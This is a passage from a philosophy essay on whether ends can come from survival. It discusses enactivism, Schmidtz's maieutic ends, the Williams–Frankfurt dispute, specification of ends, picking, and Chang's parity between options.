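Some philosophers would say that facts give rise to "oughts" even in organisms that cannot reflect. According to enactivists, a bacterium that swims towards sugar is already following a norm that it sets for itself by staying alive. If so, every living thing is subject to "oughts", including people who doubt that an "ought" can come from an "is".

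In *Enactivism, action and normativity* (2015), Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo reject this with an argument based on Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then 1,004 and 1,008. When his teacher objects, he says he was going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4", so his past behaviour can't show that he has now made a mistake.

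The same problem arises for bacteria. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. This is a mistake if its rule is "swim towards food", but correct if its rule is "swim towards whatever triggers certain receptors". We couldn't tell from a complete record of its movements which rule it is following, if it is following either.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that norms are essentially social. If the woman says *eu sabo* for "I know" in her Portuguese class, her teacher will correct her to *eu sei*. She can then learn to correct herself and others, whereas nobody corrects the bacterium. They also deny that calling something wrong describes a fact about it, as calling it salty does. Evaluating is one of the many other things people do with language, along with joking and giving orders.

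An enactivist can reply that the need to stay alive provides a standard even without a teacher. A bacterium that keeps swimming towards useless chemicals may starve, regardless of what anybody says about it. Biologists need some way to distinguish a healthy heart from a failing one, and a heart can presumably fail even where nobody talks about hearts. The social account also has a problem, since a whole community can be wrong, as slave-owning communities were.

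But a standard of this kind doesn't have to give anyone a reason. An alarm clock that doesn't ring is faulty by the standard of its purpose, but its owner may be glad of the sleep. Contraception stops a healthy reproductive system from doing what it evolved to do, and most people who use it see nothing wrong with that. Even if biology contains norms, the doubter can ask why she should care about them, as she did about the purpose of her drives.

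### Answers to "Why survive?"

Suppose a patient recovering from an illness has stopped eating and asks a friend why she should try to survive. Telling her that hunger evolved to keep people alive would be of little use. Hume would say that this fact implies nothing about what she ought to do. He would look for something she still wants, even if only to be free of pain or to see her brother again, and he wouldn't expect any reason to move someone who wanted nothing.

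Spencer would tell an agent to survive if she and the people her life affects can expect more happiness than misery from it. Moore would say that no definition of "good" can settle the question, and that she has to consider what her life would contain. He thought the best things by far were affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty, so he could offer those as reasons to survive. A value naturalist might give her either answer, depending on what he thinks goodness has turned out to be.

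Suppose a woman is ill, has no appetite and doesn't feel that her life is valuable. A realist can tell her that it is. Street would deny that it is valuable independently of what anybody values, but she needn't take the woman's present indifference as final. Illness can distort judgement, and Street's test is what would survive reflection on everything the woman values. Korsgaard would ask who the woman is besides a patient. If she still values herself as a sister or a friend, she has reasons to eat that don't depend on having an appetite.

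An enactivist would say that her body is already striving to live and that food matters to it. Heras-Escribano and colleagues would answer that her body isn't following a rule, and that reasons belong to the exchanges in which people ask things of one another and reply. On their account, her friend can't base an answer on her metabolism, but could start from the fact that somebody is sitting beside her and wants her to eat.

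## How ends are chosen when survival does not decide

A patient who recovers her wish to live will eventually be in the same position as the woman with the free year. She wants to stay alive, can do so easily, and has to find something to do. On a common view, reasoning can't help her much with that choice. Bertrand Russell wrote in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954) that reason means choosing the right means to an end and has nothing to do with choosing ends. If he was right, the woman can reason about how to learn Portuguese but not about whether to want to.

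Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that people can work out what to want for its own sake using only ordinary reasoning about means. They can choose a final end as a means to something else, and then pursue it for its own sake.

### Four kinds of end

When someone wakes up wanting to run two miles, the run may be a final end for him, or an instrumental end if he is running for his health. He may instead want some aerobic exercise, and running is a form of it. Schmidtz calls the run a *constitutive end* in this case, meaning an end pursued as a way of carrying out a broader one. An exercise bike would also give him that exercise, so he can ask which is easier on his knees and which will disturb the neighbours.

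Schmidtz adds the *maieutic end*, which an agent achieves by coming to have other ends. (The word comes from the Greek for midwifery, to which Socrates compared his teaching.) Schmidtz's example is Kate, who as a teenager had no idea what to do with her life but wanted to do something. She achieved her goal of settling on a career by deciding to become a surgeon, and she came to pursue surgery for its own sake.

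Settling on a career differs from a broad end such as getting exercise. The runner is still trying to get exercise while he runs, but Kate is no longer trying to settle on a career when she goes to medical school, because she settled on one when she decided to go.

### Reasons for choosing and reasons for pursuing

Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it later. So even if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery need not be only a means for her. Schmidtz, for example, may have cultivated his love of writing partly because it would help him get a job at a research university. It doesn't follow that he now writes only for the sake of his job, and he may well want to keep writing after he retires.

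We can tell the two cases apart by taking away the further end, much as an experimenter spoils a rat's food to find out why it presses a lever. If Kate became a surgeon only for the prestige and then stops caring about prestige, she has no reason to continue. If she became a surgeon in order to settle on a career, she achieved that end long ago but can still have good reason to operate. She still values having a career, but she doesn't need to pursue one unless she loses the one she has.

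Love is a clearer case than work. Before Kate met her husband, she wanted to find someone to love. Suppose he dies. If she had loved him only as a means of having someone to love, she could simply start looking again. But she can't, because she has lost him in particular.

Schmidtz accepts that whether people's reasons change in this way is an empirical question. They don't always, since some people settle on a career and then pursue it only for the money. He claims that they can, and if so, the woman with the free year can sensibly look for an end before she finds any of her options worth pursuing for its own sake. Her maieutic end is to settle on something to do, but this doesn't rank her options, because she would achieve it by choosing the boat, Portuguese or Italian.

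### Why a survivor needs other ends

People don't choose all their ends. Most people find that they want to survive and to be good at what they do. Schmidtz thinks they need no reason to have such unchosen ends but would need one to reject them, so these ends can serve as a fairly stable basis for judging other ends.

When getting food takes all day, nobody needs an end beyond survival. Once survival is easy, a reflective person may notice that she isn't surviving for the sake of anything, and Schmidtz thinks this tends to weaken her will to survive. Her goal of surviving therefore gives her a reason to find things to live for. Once she finds them, she has a further reason to survive, because survival is a means to almost any end. Her ends then support one another in a circle. For example, she may stay alive partly to finish a boat she is working on. She took up the boat to have something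 to live for, and she wanted something to live for partly because it would help her stay alive. Schmidtz compares survival to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at the start and then leaves behind.

Schmidtz (2008), in *Reasons for Altruism*, extends this argument to concern for other people. Someone who cares only about herself has less to live for than someone who also cares about her friends, and much of what people want from life comes to them because they matter to others. Caring about other people can draw her attention away from her health, but it also makes her health more worth having, provided she comes to care about them for their own sake. If she visited a sick neighbour only for as long as the visits lengthened her own life, she wouldn't have gained much to live for.

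Some evidence suggests that having things to live for helps people survive. In 2016, Randy Cohen and colleagues combined ten studies of about 136,000 people and found that those with a stronger sense of purpose had about a 17 per cent lower risk of dying during the studies. Illness can also weaken people's sense of purpose, so purpose itself may reduce the risk by less than that.

The argument is weaker as advice to everyone. A contented person may never ask what she is surviving for, and she isn't making a mistake if she doesn't. Someone with no wish to live can't start from survival, though Schmidtz suggests that a desire for happiness or a dislike of boredom might take its place. The same reasoning would also support learning Italian or collecting beer mats as well as it supports the boat, so it gives the woman a reason to adopt some end, but not a reason to adopt a particular one.

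### Whether projects or the love of life comes first

Schmidtz lets survival and a person's other ends support each other. Bernard Williams and Harry Frankfurt disagreed about which comes first.

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Williams observed that many desires depend on the assumption that one will be alive. A man wants a dentist to fill his tooth next week because he expects to be alive then, but this desire gives him no reason to stay alive. A *categorical desire*, such as wanting to finish a book or bring up his daughter, doesn't depend on that assumption and gives him a reason to go on living. Williams's example of someone who has run out of such desires is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Bored and indifferent to everything, she refuses another dose and dies.

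Williams also wrote about *ground projects*. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains that a ground project is a categorical desire that gives a person's life its meaning and motivates him to go on living. It may conflict radically with morality, but it needn't be selfish, and a project that has given him a reason to live for years may even require him to sacrifice his life.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, says that Williams "has it backward". Frankfurt thinks people look for projects because they already intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. We agree that a man had a reason to defend himself against an attacker without asking what projects he had. Frankfurt traces this reason to a love of living, which he thinks presumably comes from natural selection and doesn't rest on further reasons. People can love life without enjoying it, since many put up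 with great suffering to stay alive. In his view, those who want to die hate their misery and would rather end that than their lives.

The order matters most for people who have no project at the moment. Suppose a woman has just finished her doctorate, has found nothing else she wants to do, and steps in front of a bus. On Williams's view, she has a reason to jump back only if she still has some categorical desire, such as a wish to see her brother married. On Frankfurt's view, she has a reason even without such a desire, and most people would surely agree.

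Frankfurt's view is less helpful to the patient who has stopped eating. He thinks people demand reasons for living only when their urge to live has become very weak. There would be little point in reminding her of a love she no longer feels, but a project might still move her. Frankfurt complains that Williams's account fits only seriously depressed people, but they are among those most likely to ask why they should go on.

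Elina's case fits both views. Williams can say that she had no reason left to live, and Frankfurt can say that she loved life but hated endless boredom, which he counts among the things people can't help wanting to avoid. Both would expect her to take the elixir if something held her interest again.

Even in Frankfurt's order, survival isn't the goal behind all the others. He lists several other concerns that he considers similarly basic, including health, contact with other people and freedom from chronic suffering, and he doesn't derive them from the love of living. Settling his dispute with Williams also wouldn't help the woman with the free year rank her options. If she needs a project to have a reason to live, the boat or Portuguese could become one, and if she needs one only to avoid boredom, either would do. The two views differ on what happens if all of a person's projects fail. If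 Williams is right, she may lose her reason to live, whereas on Frankfurt's view she would normally still want to live and could look for another project.

### Comparing possible ends

Schmidtz suggests that people compare possible ends by asking how much each would give them to live for. He likens this to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. An investor learns from that advice what success would be, but not when to sell.

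A pursuit gives someone more to live for if it seems important to her, and it often seems important because other people depend on her. But the most important cause isn't always the best choice. A man may get more from coaching a children's football team than from trying to end world hunger, if the size of that task makes him feel helpless. A pursuit should also suit the person's abilities. Kate plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so the guitar will never give her the sense of competence she gets from surgery. Finally, a pursuit should be hard enough to stay interesting. People who build model ships would soon lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble.

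These questions can help the woman with the free year. Her neighbour may depend on her, whereas nobody depends on her Portuguese. If she has no patience with tools, the boat may only frustrate her. She could divide the year among all her options, but Schmidtz warns that people who race between half-hearted projects can end up with less to live for.

Someone who asks which life would give her the most to live for can't rely entirely on how satisfied she expects to be. Schmidtz imagines a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because his devotion to it has stunted his capacity to care about anything else. He is as satisfied as he can now be, but he might have been capable of more if he had lived differently. Someone choosing between lives therefore has to consider how each would affect her ability to find things important.

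### Making a vague end definite

A person often has trouble choosing because her end is vague. She may want a good year, and beyond that a good life, without knowing what would count as either. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). David Wiggins argued instead, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), that "what contributes to our ends" covers what an end consists in as well as the means to it. On this reading, someone who wants a good life has to work out what a good life would be before she can look for means to it.

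Henry Richardson developed this idea, called *specification*, into a theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, someone specifies an end by adding relevant details, such as what she will do, where, when, how and with whom, so that anything that satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. For example, "speak Portuguese well enough to follow a conversation by December" specifies "learn a language", but "get a certificate in Portuguese" doesn't, because she could get one by cheating.

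Specifying an end, unlike finding a means to it, changes what counts as success. Suppose the woman first decides that a good year is one in which she learns a great deal. She then imagines a year alone with a grammar book and finds the prospect bleak. The book may be the most efficient way to learn, but she realizes that her description of a good year left something out. She might now say that a good year is one in which she learns something difficult with other people.

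Wiggins thought that no rule could replace judgement here. Richardson's standard was that a good specification makes a person's ends fit together and support one another better. If the sick neighbour used to build boats and would enjoy giving advice, the woman could specify "keep him company" and "make something" so that an afternoon with him in the boatyard would satisfy both. These ends, which had competed for her time, would then support each other.

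Schmidtz doubts that this counts as deliberating about ends. A man can consider whether to run two miles without asking whether to exercise at all, or whether to wear a maroon tie without asking whether to wear a suit. That is true, but the runner already knows what exercise is, while the woman doesn't yet know what she means by a good life. When she decides that it must include looking after other people, she acquires an end that may conflict with some of her old ones, which wouldn't normally happen when someone chooses a maroon tie.

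Survival can be specified too, but this doesn't help someone derive her other ends from it. She could specify "stay alive" as "stay alive as someone who keeps her promises". Everything that satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one, but she added the promises herself and could just as easily have added a taste for boats. Richardson's standard also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since a good year with the boat and a good year with Portuguese may each fit everything else she cares about.

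### Picking

Sometimes a person faces a tie that no further thought could break. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described this case in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). In their terms, people *choose* when they decide for reasons, and *pick* when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have either than neither. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to prefer any one of them, so she picks one.

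The shopper could toss a coin, but she would still have to pick which can heads stood for. Anyone who could act only with a reason to prefer one option would be stuck, like the donkey in the old story that starves between two equal piles of hay. The forager choosing his working hours is in the shopper's position if he cares only about staying alive.

In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) argues that people may have to pick even when they aren't indifferent. He borrows an example from John Pollock, in which an immortal man owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that he would always do better to wait another day before drinking it. No day is best, and he is never indifferent between two days because the wine is better on the later one. If he always waits for a better day, he will never drink the wine. So he might decide to drink it by the end of the year and settle on New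 Year's Eve. He can justify picking some date because that is better than never drinking the wine, even though he can't justify picking New Year's Eve over the day after.

The woman is in a similar position if she keeps looking for a better way to spend her year, since each week of looking uses up part of it. Schmidtz describes two rules for stopping. An *optimiser* stops when she no longer expects to gain more than she loses by searching further. Suppose another week of searching would use up 1 unit of value and has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a plan worth 5 units more than her best so far. The expected net gain is 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5, so she should stop. With a 30 per cent chance, it would be 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5, and she should continue. A *satisficer* stops when she finds a plan that is good enough. As Schmidtz points out, people often don't have the figures an optimiser needs, and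 the woman could more easily search for up to one month and then take the best plan she had found.

### Reasons that permit several options

Picking seems right for soup, and perhaps for two equally appealing grammar books, but strange for deciding between looking after a sick man and restoring a boat. The woman isn't indifferent between these and may care a great deal about both.

Joseph Raz argued in *Incommensurability and Agency* (1997) that situations like hers are normal. He thought that reasons more often make several options eligible than require one, so a person can choose any of the eligible options without acting against reason. On a competing view, the balance of reasons always requires one option unless two or more are exactly tied. Her reasons explain why the boat is worth choosing, but don't show that she would be wrong to choose Portuguese. Her choice between them depends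 on her will, and need not depend on a further reason that she has failed to notice.

We can test whether two options are equal by slightly improving one of them. Suppose the woman has thought carefully about the boat at £4,000 and the Portuguese class, and judges that neither would be a better way to spend the year. The seller then takes £100 off the boat. The argument goes as follows:

1. The boat at £3,900 is better than the same boat at £4,000.
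2. The boat at £3,900 is still not better than Portuguese.
3. If the boat at £4,000 and Portuguese were equally good, anything better than that boat would be better than Portuguese.
4. So the boat at £4,000 and Portuguese are not equally good.

She also judged that neither is better, so the boat is neither better nor worse than Portuguese, nor equal to it. The soup cans are different, because if a shop takes 5p off one of two identical cans, a shopper who cares about her money should buy that one. The woman could try the same test on Portuguese and Italian. If a slightly cheaper textbook would be enough to settle her choice, the languages were equal for her, and she could have picked either one.

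Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took a result like the one with the boat as a sign that the options can't be ranked against each other, and called such options incommensurable. Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that the options can still be compared, because there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*.

Chang argues against calling them incomparable by imagining a chain of small changes. A Portuguese class whose teacher never turns up is clearly worse than the boat, so the two are comparable. Small improvements could gradually make that class as good as the real one. Chang finds it hard to believe that one such improvement could make comparable options incomparable. If it couldn't, the real class and the boat are comparable too. Critics reply that similar reasoning would show that a man with a full head of hair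 is bald, since adding one hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald.

One objection is that the woman may not know which option is better. Suppose the boat is worth 70 units to her and Portuguese 75, and £100 is worth 1 unit. The discounted boat is then worth 71, so Portuguese is better with or without the discount. Chang answers with a simpler case. Someone has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She doesn't seem to lack any information about how they taste. John Broome offered a different explanation in 1997, that "better than" is vague in such cases, so it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

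Whichever explanation is right, the test bears on whether the woman has a unifying goal. If she ranked her options by a single quantity that she could measure precisely, any small improvement to one option would break a tie. For example, if she cared only about the best chance of survival, one life jacket could decide her choice. Ullmann-Margalit (2007) makes a related point in *Difficult Choices*. On theories that say rational people maximise some value, no choice is difficult in principle, and only the calculation can be difficult. Yet the woman may still find her choice difficult when she has nothing left to calculate.

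### Keeping to a choice

Options on a par create a problem for someone who keeps changing her mind. Suppose the woman plans to buy the boat at £3,900. She may drop this plan and learn Portuguese instead, since the boat isn't better. A month later she may go back to the boat, since Portuguese isn't better either, but the boat now costs £4,000 again. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they leave her £100 poorer and a month behind.

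She can avoid this by sticking to her choice. Chang thinks that a person can also create a new reason for one of several options on a par by committing herself to it. If the woman commits herself to the boat, she gains a new reason to restore it. She couldn't give herself a reason to eat mud this way because, on Chang's view, commitments can create reasons only when the other reasons don't settle the matter.

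How can a person create a reason just by deciding to have one, and why couldn't she cancel it as easily? Schmidtz's account explains much of the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. The woman picks the boat without a decisive reason, learns to use the tools, gets to know the people at the yard, and gradually becomes someone to whom the boat matters. By then she has ordinary reasons to finish it. He adds that people may regret the options they didn't choose, but that the regret can fade as they grow into their choice.

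Some choices change people so much that their present values are an uncomfortable basis for choosing. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, argued that the usual theory of decisions works mainly for medium-sized ones, and that very small and very large ones need separate treatment. She used the word "opting" for large personal decisions that transform whoever makes them, and contrasted it with conversion and with drifting. Having a child is an example. A woman who doesn't much want children may know that she would love a child of her own if she had one, so her present wishes count against having one while her later wishes would count in favour. A year of studying Portuguese probably won't change her that much, so she can choose it by the values she has now.

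### Whether these methods only uncover existing drives

Someone who thinks our ends come from our drives may object that none of these methods creates an end. When the woman imagines a lonely year of study and finds it bleak, she discovers that she is sociable. If she grows to love the boat, perhaps she always had an instinct for making things. Choosing an end would then mean gradually finding out which of her drives was strongest.

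Frankfurt would accept part of this. He argues that nothing is important to a person unless it makes a difference to something she cares about, so she can't work out what she should care about without first knowing what she does care about. This is a question of fact, and often not one she can decide, since people can't start or stop loving something at will. So he would advise the woman to find out what she can't help caring about. He allows that people can sometimes arrange their lives so that love is more likely to develop, which is close to what Schmidtz recommends.

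Psychology experiments have faced the same objection. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate them all again. Their ratings rose for the appliance they had chosen and fell for the one they had rejected. He took this as evidence that choosing had changed their preferences. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the same pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed, because ratings are imprecise and a woman's choice gives extra information about what she preferred from the start.

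Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem in the same year by making people choose blindly. They told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to read, and asked them to choose one. The screen showed only meaningless symbols, so a choice couldn't reveal an existing preference. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they believed they had chosen. Their ratings didn't rise this way when a computer made the choice. The effect was small, and rating a holiday is very different from devoting a year to a boat, but the result suggests that choosing something can make people like it more.

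Even if choices never changed people's drives, an agent's drives might not determine her ends. Identical twins with the same drives and the same free year might toss a coin to decide which of them will restore a boat and which will learn Portuguese. Five years later, one might run a boatyard and the other translate novels, with neither wanting to change places. Both twins had a drive to make things and a drive to communicate. A theorist could cite the first drive to explain the boatbuilder's career and the second to explain the translator's, but he would have swapped the explanations if the coin had landed the other way.

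The objection is right that the twins' drives still limited what they could come to love. If neither could bear working outdoors, the one who got the boat would probably have given it up by spring. But someone who knew everything about their drives before the toss couldn't have predicted which twin would be heartbroken if the boatyard burned down.
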